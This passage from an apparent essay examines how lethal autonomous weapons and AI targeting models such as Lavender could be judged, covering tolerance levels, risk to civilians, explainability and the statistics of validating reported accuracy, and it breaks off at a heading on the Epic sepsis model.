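Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, develop the comparison in reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He concluded that nobody would be responsible, because the designers built the aircraft to act on its own, the commander could not control what it did, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He also concluded that armies must not use weapons likely to kill in this way. Simpson and Müller answer that people who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for what it does, just as adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for what the children do, although the children partly act for themselves.

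They do accept that some wrongful deaths could be nobody's fault, which they explain using a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system must reach. People set this level by weighing the cost of building the system against its value, the expected harm from failure and who would suffer that harm. For example, a bridge might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. The driver is to blame if it collapses under a 7-ton truck, and the builder is to blame if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand. But if it falls in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to strengthen it against such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

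A single collapse can show that a bridge was too weak. Drugs are harder to judge. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, an antimalarial that makes some people hallucinate. Suppose that no more than one patient in 1,000 should have this side effect, and that a man called Andy has it. His case alone doesn't show whether the drug is within tolerance. To find out, a regulator has to know how many people took the drug, how many of them hallucinated and how well it protected the whole group from malaria.

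Simpson and Müller consider a tolerance level that would allow an attack on one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If a weapon met that standard and soldiers used it as intended, no one would be to blame for the non-combatants it killed. Neither a victim's family nor the army could use a single strike to show whether the weapon met the standard. The reasoning seems sound, but applying it requires a count of strikes and deaths, and the attacking side may be the only one with those records.

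Simpson and Müller say that the company selling mefloquine is responsible for the harm it knows the drug can cause, and may owe compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug. By the same reasoning, an army could owe compensation for deaths that its weapon's tolerance level allowed, even if it was not to blame for them.

### Shifting risk onto civilians

A strict tolerance level allows no failures. Simpson and Müller set out, then reject, a serious argument for holding autonomous weapons to this standard. In this argument, civilians have not consented to the risk and get nothing from it. Meanwhile, the attacker's soldiers are safer off the battlefield, so the attacker seems to have moved the danger from them to foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller compare this to a *Wind in the Willows* world in which only Toads have cars. The other animals gain nothing from the driving, and whenever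 a car hits one of them, someone is to blame, usually a Toad.

Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to decide when it is fair to redistribute risk. In it, each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. Policies E and F come from Lenman, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
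| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

F saves nine more lives than E by making a million people five times as likely to die as they were before. Lenman's Precaution Thesis rules this out because it requires anyone who imposes a risk to take all reasonable precautions, to aim them at the safety of each person affected, and to be able to justify the result to each of them.

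Whether autonomous weapons resemble policy F depends on the risk people already face without them. Simpson and Müller define *r*1 as the risk of the enemy's non-combatants being killed unjustly in operations by an all-human force, and *r*2 as the same risk when the force includes autonomous weapons. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers below are better off if they are less likely to drown than before.

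If *r*2 is below *r*1, the weapons resemble policy G, because the soldiers' risk disappears, the civilians' risk falls and nobody's rises. Policy H would be fairer, but it is not available, because the machines remove only soldiers from danger. Rejecting G for its inequality would leave people in more danger than necessary. Simpson and Müller therefore require an autonomous weapon's *r*2 to be lower than *r*1 and as low as is technologically feasible, though not necessarily zero. They also say that a weapon could meet both conditions and still be wrong to use, for example because it made going to war too easy.

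The argument works if all civilians face roughly the same risk, but they may not. Simpson and Müller suggest that autonomous weapons in Syria could pick out pick-up trucks with heavy machine guns mounted on the back. A model might sometimes mistake a load of pipes for a gun. Suppose that a million civilians each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed unjustly by human soldiers, so that 100 deaths are expected. With the model, the risk falls to 1 in 20,000 for 990,000 of them but rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, for the 10,000 who drive pick-ups. Expected deaths fall to about 60. The drivers are in the same position as the unlucky minority under policy F. If the Precaution Thesis protects each person, *r*2 has to be lower for the drivers too, and a test that measures only overall accuracy cannot show that it is.

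### Consent and benefit

Individual patients accept the risk of a drug's side effects because they expect to benefit overall, a point Müller (2016) himself makes in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*. A civilian near a target has not agreed to the risk, and the weapon is not being used for her benefit.

The lack of consent is the easier problem. Doctors treat unconscious patients without their consent, and the expected benefit justifies it. Simpson and Müller argue similarly that civilians could reasonably agree to the weapon if it puts them in less danger than soldiers would.

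The benefit is more doubtful because the danger in *r*1 comes from the army that wants to use the weapon, whereas the dam protects villagers from floods that nobody caused. Simpson and Müller's baseline assumes that the army would carry out its operations with or without the new weapon. If the army would not otherwise have attacked, the right baseline for the people nearby is no attack, and even a very accurate weapon puts them in more danger.

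Civilians also cannot withdraw from the risk, whereas a patient who hallucinates on mefloquine can stop taking it, and doctors who see enough bad reactions can stop prescribing it. According to the Blavatnik School of Government memo, a country at war gains from protecting its soldiers, has no direct interest in protecting foreign civilians, and is tempted to "off-load" risk onto those civilians. The memo therefore proposes creating national and international licensing bodies and making it a war crime for a manufacturer to distribute a weapon that falls below the standard.

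Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest something closer to collective consent, in which an international forum would decide how much risk is tolerable, taking into account civilian populations and humanitarian organisations as well as armed forces. They admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community. Even a well-designed forum would represent civilians in general, without asking the people living where a weapon would be used.

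### Counting every attack

A model that makes fewer mistakes can still kill more civilians if the army attacks more often. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks and 10 of them hit the wrong target. It then adopts a model that halves the error rate to 5%. The model also finds targets much faster, so the army now makes 1,000 attacks, and 50 of them hit the wrong target, five times as many as before. If each wrongful attack kills as many people as before, wrongful deaths also rise fivefold. To cause fewer wrongful deaths than before with ten times as many attacks, the army would need an error rate below 1%.

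Simpson and Müller's definition allows for this, because *r*2 is the risk from the force's operations as a whole. The earlier Blavatnik School of Government memo is looser and would permit a weapon whose "rates of compliance" with the law of war are better than those of humans. A weapon could meet that standard while civilians became less safe. Anyone who cites accuracy per attack as evidence that *r*2 is below *r*1 is confusing a rate with the overall risk.

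A faster weapon would quite likely lead to more attacks. Müller grants that autonomous weapons make it easier for a commander to decide on an attack and for a state to keep up a low-level war. He expects the risk of war to fall again once the other side has the same weapons, and he thinks remote-controlled weapons have much the same effect. But insurgents may never get these weapons, so the risk may not fall for the people who live among them.

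More attacks could also save civilians by replacing heavy bombardment or ending a war sooner, and a fair estimate of *r*2 would include that too. But the estimate would then depend on how the army uses the model in combat, which nobody can find out by testing the model alone.

Drug regulators can usually judge a drug mostly by its rate of side effects, without considering how many people take it. If doctors prescribe ten times as much mefloquine, ten times as many people may hallucinate, but ten times as many also get protection from malaria, so each new patient has an expected benefit to weigh against the risk. People living beside a target get no such benefit from an extra attack, so judging a weapon requires knowing the total harm.

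### As low as feasible

An all-human force is a fairly easy standard for autonomous weapons to meet. The Blavatnik School of Government memo points out that remotely operated weapons protect soldiers just as well as autonomous ones and leave the choice of targets to people. It therefore allows autonomous killing only for a compelling military reason: the fighting is too fast for people, there are too many machines for people to control, or the radio link may fail.

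The feasibility requirement supports the same conclusion. An opaque model that does better than soldiers still fails the requirement if a human check or a more transparent model would lower *r*2 further. This is stricter than the FDA's standard, which requires only that a new drug beat a placebo.

How much stricter depends on cost, and Simpson and Müller are not quite consistent about it. They count the cost of building a system when they define a tolerance level, but "technologically feasible" seems to leave it out. They probably mean something like "as low as reasonably practicable", a British standard that Blanchard and colleagues mention. That standard applies in safety-critical industries and guides risk management in the health system.

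Before anyone uses the weapon, *r*2 is only an estimate, and the evidence for it may be strong or weak. Blanchard and colleagues adopt a proposal by the risk researcher Terje Aven to take this into account. Suppose that experts put the probability of erroneous targeting in the lowest of five bands, but on weak evidence. They might then treat it as seriously as an event in the next band up for which the evidence is strong. Evidence counts as stronger when relevant data are available, the assumptions are sound, experts agree and people understand the processes involved. An army that cannot explain its model lacks that understanding. On this approach it could still use the model, but it should first require a wider gap between *r*1 and its estimate of *r*2.

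### Predictability instead of explanation

Many people think that opacity rules a weapon out. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who quit her job in protest at her company's work. O'Sullivan says that if someone asks "Why did you kill that person", having no answer "simply will not do — morally, legally, or practically". Blanchard and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

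Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks that soldiers mainly need to be able to predict when a system will work and when it will not, which they can learn without knowing why. Explanations help engineers design the system and work out what went wrong with it. If a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody can read an explanation during the attack. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover everything the weapon might encounter, so it would be either incomplete or too long to use.

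When someone does supervise the weapon, Wood worries that explanations could make things worse. He borrows an example from Rudin, in which an image classifier is given a picture of a dog. One heat map shows the evidence that the picture is of a Siberian husky, another shows the evidence that it is of a transverse flute, and the two maps look almost the same. An operator with a few seconds to decide could easily mistake such a map for a good reason to attack. Because of the explanations, an army may also come to believe that anyone with general training can run the system.

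Wood thinks armies should treat an opaque model more like a combat assault dog. Nobody can look inside the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it for a long time knows when it will behave and when it may not. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, and doubts that describing them would help a stranger much. An animal psychologist might understand dogs better in general but predict a particular dog's behavior less well than its handler does. So Wood wants each system, or each small group of linked systems, to have its own handler who has trained with it.

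Wood's cautionary case is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork among the crew, their combat system and other units, and does not think a more explainable system would have helped. The case shows that testing a machine by itself can miss the errors people make with it.

Wood's conclusion assumes that armies test in good faith, that they set their systems to miss real targets sooner than attack wrong ones, and that the model does not keep learning in the field. The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions, as London's does on his conditions for medical models, so people who adopt it should also adopt the assumptions.

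The comparison with dogs makes the model seem easier to judge than it is. A handler works with one dog, sees what it does and soon finds out whether it was right. An analyst who receives a list of suggested targets may never learn which of them were real, and so has little chance to learn when to trust the system. Each time the developer retrains the model, its behavior may change, and the analyst has to start learning it again.

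Predicting failure can also take more understanding than Wood acknowledges. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, which cites his paper, points out that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task, place and user. One of its examples is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view. The missile usually cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one, so any competent user can predict how it will fail near civilian transmitters.

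But the user can predict this because she knows what the missile responds to. This is partial knowledge of its mechanism, like a doctor's knowledge of how the kidneys handle lithium. With an opaque model, nobody may know what it responds to, and users can then learn how it fails only by seeing it fail. Wood is right that soldiers don't need an engineer's explanation of every output, but they do need to know which features of a scene are likely to fool the model, and someone has to identify those features for them.

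O'Sullivan's question also concerns people other than soldiers. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that anything we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him "as a subject", in a way that he could recognise. Simpson and Müller respond to the worry that autonomous weapons fail this test by arguing that what counts as disrespect is partly a matter of convention. Shelling people from miles away no longer seems less respectful than fighting them face to face, and Simpson and Müller expect robots to become normal in the same way. They may be right about the manner of killing, but getting used to a weapon doesn't give anyone a reason for choosing a particular person to kill. A gunner can usually say why a trench was a target, while an army that acts only on an opaque score cannot say why it chose the man it killed.

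### Certification

M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for formal certification in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She thinks the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want people to keep over weapons is often an illusion, because a pilot who is stressed, short of time and working with poor information cannot judge well.

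She gives two examples. In 1994 American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. In 1999 the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a poor review let the wrong coordinates through. Cases like these suggest that *r*1 is not especially low, which makes it easier to show that *r*2 is lower.

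Cummings would certify targeting at two levels. Senior people decide that a particular building or person is a legitimate target, and under what conditions. The weapon then has to find that target and recognise it better than a human would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the second standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, using scene matching that involves no machine learning. If a weapon were shown to identify moving targets better than people too, she says, armies would be obliged to use it. Simpson and Müller claim only that using such a weapon could be permissible.

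In 2019 she did not think any machine-learning system was close. Image classifiers misidentified a school bus lying on its side, and vehicles often lie at odd angles on a battlefield. She also thought engineers did not know how to test such systems well enough to predict their errors. The models have changed a great deal since then, but Kuntz (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the US Department of Defense still lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be.

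Cummings wants industry and the armed forces to carry the burden of proof. At the time, the United States protected weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, and she would end that protection. It does not fit the comparison with medicines very well, because in Müller and Simpson's account a drug company remains liable for a badly designed drug.

Her scheme does not cover some current targeting models. It tests whether a weapon can recognise a target that people have already approved, but a model that searches communications records and suggests whom to attack helps people decide which targets to approve. The embassy bombing shows why this matters, because an accurate weapon will still hit the wrong building if planners choose it.

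### Whether medicine's ignorance has an equivalent

London's premise that causal knowledge is patchy may not hold for targeting. Following Swartout, he says a proper explanation draws on both a "domain model" of the causes at work and the "domain principles" that make a decision reasonable.

Many of the principles of targeting are already written down. The law of war lets forces attack combatants and military objects. It protects civilians, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, and it requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt. People decided on these rules rather than discovering them by experiment. A medical model might usefully discover that an unsuspected feature of a scan predicts recovery, but a targeting model could not discover a new kind of person whom it is lawful to attack.

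Diagnoses have written criteria too, and doctors argue about them, as the 44 definitions of acute kidney injury show. But doctors can adopt a new definition when it better predicts how patients will fare, whereas an army is not allowed to redefine "combatant" to make its model more accurate.

Testers cannot measure accuracy on some legal judgements because there is no agreed right answer. A commander must weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* quotes Germany's view that "no abstract calculations [are] possible" in assessing that advantage. London's preference for measured accuracy over explanation therefore cannot be applied to these judgements.

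It is often uncertain whether a particular person or vehicle meets the criteria. On this question, his premise fits some targets much better than others. Engineers understand why a tank has its shape and why it gives off heat in a recognisable pattern. A model that identifies tanks is therefore more like the bridge in London's example than like lithium, and it is reasonable to ask what the model is responding to. Testing is also comparatively easy, since testers can park real tanks and trucks in front of the sensor.

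When the targets are people, no well-established theory connects their phone calls and movements with membership of an armed group, so a model that links them relies on the kind of unexplained regularity that London accepts in medicine. But testers cannot line up known fighters and known civilians as they can tanks and trucks, and after a strike the army may never learn who the dead person was. Müller similarly expected weapons that recognise tanks or submarines to be fairly feasible, and weapons that tell individual combatants from non-combatants to be "very difficult" for some time. London's justification for doing without an explanation is therefore strongest for individual people, but the test results that are supposed to replace the explanation are also hardest to get for them.

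## Measuring whether a targeting model is right

Before testers can measure a model's accuracy, they have to choose an endpoint, meaning what counts as a correct output. They also need ground truth for each case from a source other than the model and the data it used. Breast screening meets both requirements fairly well. Doctors settle a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. The pathologist looks at cells, whereas the software looked at an X-ray, so whatever fooled the software is unlikely to fool the pathologist. Women whose scans look clear don't get biopsies, but the MASAI investigators could count the cancers that appeared later.

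Medical answers are not perfect either, since pathologists sometimes disagree about a sample. But their mistakes have little to do with the software's, so they usually make a good model look slightly worse than it is. If a model and the person checking it rely on the same misleading evidence, the model looks better than it is.

### What counts as a correct flag

Testers know which objects on a test range are tanks because they parked them there, but a tank is not a lawful target when its crew is surrendering. According to Sparrow's *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015), tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle.

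If testers score each output only as "tank" or "not a tank", an attack on a surrendering crew counts as a success. Testers could stage surrenders on a test range, but real ones are harder to label because surrender depends on what the crew intends, and soldiers sometimes fake it.

Sparrow also suggests that a robot might pick out enemy soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Testers could easily measure how well this finds people with guns. But guards and policemen carry guns too, so carrying one is a surrogate endpoint, like the suppressed heartbeats in CAST.

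A reported accuracy figure could refer to any of the following endpoints, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

| A flag counts as correct if | Evidence that could settle it | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| the object is a tank | testers put it there | whether the crew has surrendered |
| the man has a gun | close observation | whether he is a fighter |
| the man has links to an armed group | payrolls, membership records | whether he belongs to its military wing |
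| the man belongs to the military wing | captured rolls, his own later account | whether the phone that analysts are tracking is still his |
| the person killed was that man | identification of the body | who else died |

### What an attack does to the evidence

A surgeon who removes a tumour sends it to a laboratory, so the treatment also helps to show whether the diagnosis was right. An air strike is more likely to destroy the evidence. It may kill the suspect and the people who knew him, and burn his phone and papers, in a place the attacking army does not control. Independent evidence may still turn up later, when soldiers capture membership lists, prisoners talk, or armed groups announce the deaths of their own members. But it covers only some of the dead, and they are not a random sample, since a group has more reason to commemorate a commander than a new recruit.

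Record-keeping can make the problem worse. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* alleges that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone killed after being flagged, which made it impossible to audit the system's errors. The article is a fiercely partisan summary by Turkey's state broadcaster of an investigation by +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, so the allegation is second-hand and needs confirmation. If it is true, any accuracy figure based on those records would be 100%, however many of the dead were civilians.

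### The reported check on Lavender

Much of the public argument about accuracy concerns Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They describe a model that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers trained it on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find other people with similar features. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. According to the six officers, this produced as many as 37,000 names.

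At first Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, the officers say, intelligence personnel "manually" checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They found it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without finding out why it had selected someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

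One senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that at this stage he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man. The military wings had no women, so the army assumed that a female target must be a mistake. The check could not reveal that Lavender had wrongly marked a man. B. was describing his own practice, but later accounts present it as a general rule, and TRT Haber gives 20 seconds as the army's average.

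The reported check was sensible in some ways. It used a random sample of the people Lavender had selected, so the 90% estimates positive predictive value, which is the right measure for this purpose. The sample was also large enough. If it contained 300 people, chance alone would shift the result by only about three percentage points either way.

The endpoint is more troubling. +972 Magazine says that the checkers looked for affiliation with Hamas, but later in the same article it takes the result to mean that 10% of the targets were not in Hamas's *military wing*. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so someone could be affiliated with Hamas without being in its military wing. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the term just as loosely, they would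 have confirmed some civilians as correct targets. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* similarly says that Lavender misidentified about 10% of targets "even by its own lax criteria".

The training method also made a separate check necessary. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says that Lavender used positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give a model some confirmed positive cases, here militants, and leave everyone else unlabelled. The unlabelled group mixes civilians with unidentified fighters. When someone in that group gets a high score, developers cannot tell from the data whether the model has found a fighter or mistaken a civilian for one. Lavender's developers therefore could not have used the training data alone to learn how often it wrongly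 flagged civilians.

The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold used when the checkers drew their sample. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the model then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people above the original threshold are fighters. If lowering it adds 500 people, half of them fighters, the positive predictive value falls from 90% to 77%. TRT Haber applies the 10% error rate to all 37,000 names and gets about 3,700 mistakes, but nobody has shown that the same threshold produced the sample and the longer list.

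Other errors happened between identifying a target and carrying out the strike. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home. In these cases, a checker could correctly confirm that the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas, and the strike would still kill the wrong person.

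### The military's reply and the later evidence

The IDF rejects most of this account. In its reply to the Guardian newspaper, it said that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it used no AI to predict whether a person was a terrorist. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) repeats that inclusion in the database can never be the only basis for attacking someone. It says a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that the IDF kept to this position after *Naza*, a 2026 documentary about its targeting. Neither the reply nor the longer statement gives an accuracy figure.

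+972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant. He also stressed, as the IDF does, that people make the final decisions. The lecture therefore supports the officers' account of what such systems do, but not their account of how carelessly the army used Lavender.

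The officers' accounts are not fully consistent either. They say that the army began adopting Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, but one of them, E., says that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. The dates may be approximate, or different units may have done different things. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge such reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

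Later publications have repeated the 90% figure without measuring it again. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's story is not independent confirmation. In a June 2026 paper on Lavender, Rehak and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock also mention a single manual test with an error rate of about 10%, but they relied on investigative journalism, particularly Abraham's.

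*Naza*, which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, added many witnesses. It features 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence officers, according to *İsrailli askerler belgeselde Gazze'yi anlattı!*. The Jewish Chronicle's opinion piece *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* objects that most of them were intelligence officers, who prepare assessments and do not make the final decision to strike. This is a fair reason for caution about what they say of commanders, but a much weaker objection to their account of the accuracy check, because identifying targets was an intelligence officer's job.

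The IDF's own description of its tools also raises a doubt about how independent its analysts' checks are. The IDF says the tools rely on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, and that they produce no intelligence an analyst could not otherwise obtain. An analyst can examine this material without being influenced by the model's conclusion and still make the same mistake as the model, for example if a phone record links the wrong man to Hamas.

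### How 90% can mean 73%

An invented example shows how large the resulting error could be. Its numbers are not an estimate for Lavender. A model flags 1,000 people, and analysts check them using the same phone records, location data and contact lists that the model used. They confirm 900 as fighters and reject 100. Later, independent evidence, such as captured membership rolls, shows whether each of the 1,000 was a fighter.

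| | Fighters | Not fighters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts confirmed | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Analysts rejected | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All flagged | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The army would report that the model was 90% accurate, but its actual positive predictive value is 73%. If the army attacked everyone on the list because of the sample result, it would expect 100 mistakes but make 270. Attacking only the 900 confirmed people would be better, but 180 of them, one in five, would still not be fighters.

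These analysts confirm 720 of the 730 fighters but reject only 90 of the 270 non-fighters. If a policeman often calls militants, the model flags him because of those calls, and the analysts find the same calls suspicious.

The true figure can be calculated if testers know how reliable the analysts are. Let *c* be the share of flagged people whom the analysts confirm, *s* the share of real fighters whom they confirm, and *t* the share of non-fighters whom they reject. Then

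true positive predictive value = (*c* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

With *c* at 90% and *s* at 98.6%, as in the example, the answer depends heavily on *t*:

| Non-fighters whom the analysts reject | True positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 33% | 73% |
| 20% | 54% |

If the analysts rejected only 10% of non-fighters, they would confirm 90% of the list even if it contained no fighters. A larger sample would not help, because it would only make the estimate of *c* more precise.

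An army could estimate *t* with little effort. It could mix files on people it knows from other evidence to be civilians with the flagged files, hide the model's scores, and count how many of the civilians the analysts confirm as targets. The planted civilians would have to resemble the people the model is likely to get wrong, such as policemen, militants' relatives and people with second-hand phones. If they were randomly chosen schoolteachers, the analysts would easily clear them and the army would learn very little.

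### Analysts with and without the model

Without a comparison group, the true error rate would still not show whether the model improved on what the army did before. The IDF says that its tools make analysis "more informed and precise, and less prone to errors", and B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Both comparative claims are plausible, but a sample containing only people whom Lavender selected cannot test either. The checkers could have made at least a rough comparison by adding a few hundred people whom analysts had nominated without Lavender and judging every file without knowing where it came from.

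MASAI is a good pattern for a full comparison. Investigators would randomly assign incoming cases to analysts with the model or to analysts with the same raw intelligence but no model. Separate teams would be best, since an analyst who has used the model may apply what she learned from it to cases she handles without it. Each team would record whom it nominated, how confident it was and how long it took. A panel that did not know which team had nominated someone would then judge each case, using evidence that neither team had seen.

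The main endpoint would be the share of nominated people who were not fighters. The investigators would also need to count nominations, because the total number of mistakes matters as well as the rate. Suppose analysts working alone are wrong 10% of the time and the model cuts this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, investigators would need about 430 settled nominations from each group, and more if members of a team tend to make the same mistakes. A medical trial of that size would be small, but it may be hard to find independent evidence about so many people.

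An army could run much of this trial without attacking anyone. Nobody could ethically run it by killing the people each team nominated and then investigating who they were.

In an exercise, the organisers might give phones to several hundred volunteers, tell some to behave like members of a cell and the others to go about their lives, and then see whom each team nominates. The organisers know exactly who is playing a fighter, but those volunteers will behave as the organisers think fighters behave. If the model's developers have the same ideas about fighters, the model will do better in the exercise than in a war. Exercises are much more convincing for vehicles, since a real tank gives off the same heat whoever owns it.

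Old cases are more realistic. Investigators could choose people whose status later became clear, for example because soldiers captured them or found their names on a roll, and give both teams only what the army knew at the time. The developers must not have trained the model on these people, and the later evidence must not depend on the model's output. The main difficulty is that settled cases are not typical. People whom an army captures or investigates closely may be more senior or easier to identify than most people on a list of tens of thousands.

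An army could also run the model during a real conflict and seal its recommendations so that nobody acts on them. Months later, investigators would open them and compare them with whatever evidence had emerged. Many of the people whom only the model picked out would still be alive, because the army had not attacked them on its advice, and investigators could learn more about them. This is the most informative of the safe designs because no strike on those people has destroyed the evidence. However, it can't show how analysts would respond to the model's advice, and they may defer to it too readily. The army would have to test that with an exercise or a set of old cases.

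How demanding the test is also depends on what the model is compared with. Sparrow distinguishes three standards for a robot that has to recognise surrender: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they took every reasonable care, and near-perfection. He thinks that people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should accept the lowest standard, since a robot that met it would reduce the harm. People who believe that surrendering soldiers have a right to proper care should demand at least the middle one. In targeting, the gap between the lowest and middle standards could be large. A model could outperform B.'s grieving soldier without matching a careful analyst.

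For Lavender's junior targets, even the careful analyst may be the wrong standard of comparison. B. said the army had not known who the junior operatives were because it did not routinely track them before the war. Officers had previously built a case against each person by hand, for lists of only a few dozen senior commanders. Without Lavender, the army might not have nominated most of the junior targets at all. Their families' homes would then quite possibly not have been struck, and a comparison of error rates would leave this out.

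### The reply that people lack ground truth too

Defenders of targeting models can answer that all these difficulties also apply to human analysts. An army that bombs a house on an analyst's recommendation may never learn who was inside, and it has no reliable figure for its analysts' error rate. It seems unfair to require such evidence for a model when nobody has ever required it for an analyst.

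The reply is right that missing ground truth is no reason to prefer people to a model. The same reasoning rules out requiring that a model be shown to make almost no mistakes before anyone uses it, unless soldiers must meet the same requirement. A fair comparison does not need perfect ground truth. Evidence that is wrong about one case in ten, equally often for the model and for soldiers, can still show which does better, although it will make the difference look smaller.

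But this reply assumes that the panel's errors affect both groups equally, which is unlikely when the panel and the model use the same data. Suppose that analysts with the model rely on phone data, and analysts without it rely more on informants. Each group nominates 100 people, 80 of whom are fighters. A panel that judges them mostly from phone data might confirm 95 of the first group's nominations and 80 of the second's. The model would seem to have made the analysts more accurate, when it had only made them agree with the panel more often.

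The reply also doesn't provide the test results that the validation argument requires. If nobody can measure how often either the model or the analysts are wrong, the model has not been validated, and *r*2 might be above or below *r*1. An army might still have to choose between the model and the analysts, but it could not claim that tests had shown which was better.

Being able to examine a decision is more valuable when there is no ground truth. An analyst's file might say that an informant saw a man at a training camp and that the man's name appears on a payroll. Another officer can ask whether the informant is reliable and whether someone else has the same name. These checks will expose some mistakes, although they don't prove that the man is a fighter, and London would point out that the analyst's stated reasons may not be her real ones. An officer who is given only a score of 87 can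 check only the data that produced it, and may not know which parts of those data mattered.

London's argument depends on measured accuracy. An army that relies only on its own analysts' agreement has not yet measured the accuracy of a model that picks out individual people, so it cannot use his argument to dismiss a demand for reasons.

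## Whether test results hold where the model is used

Even if an army has measured a targeting model's accuracy with independent evidence, the result describes only one place, one season and one mix of vehicles and people. Doctors also prescribe drugs every day in settings that differ from those of the trials. Schou ran his lithium trial in Denmark, yet a psychiatrist in Ohio can prescribe the drug without waiting for an Ohio trial.

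She can do so because lithium acts on the body, and Danish and American bodies work in nearly the same way. Doctors know many of the exceptions and can often explain them. Lithium builds up in patients with poor kidney function wherever they live. Carbamazepine can cause a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction, and the risk is much higher in people with a gene variant that is common in parts of Asia and rare in Europe. A European trial could easily have missed this. Once researchers had identified the variant, doctors could test for it before prescribing.

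The size of a drug's benefit carries over less reliably. If a drug prevents a quarter of deaths, it saves 25 of every 1,000 patients when 10% would have died without it, but only two or three when 1% would have. Doctors can allow for this if they know how ill their patients are.

A model works on records, images or signals, which depend on who collected them, with what equipment and for what purpose. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can happen without deliberate deception.

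### The Epic sepsis model

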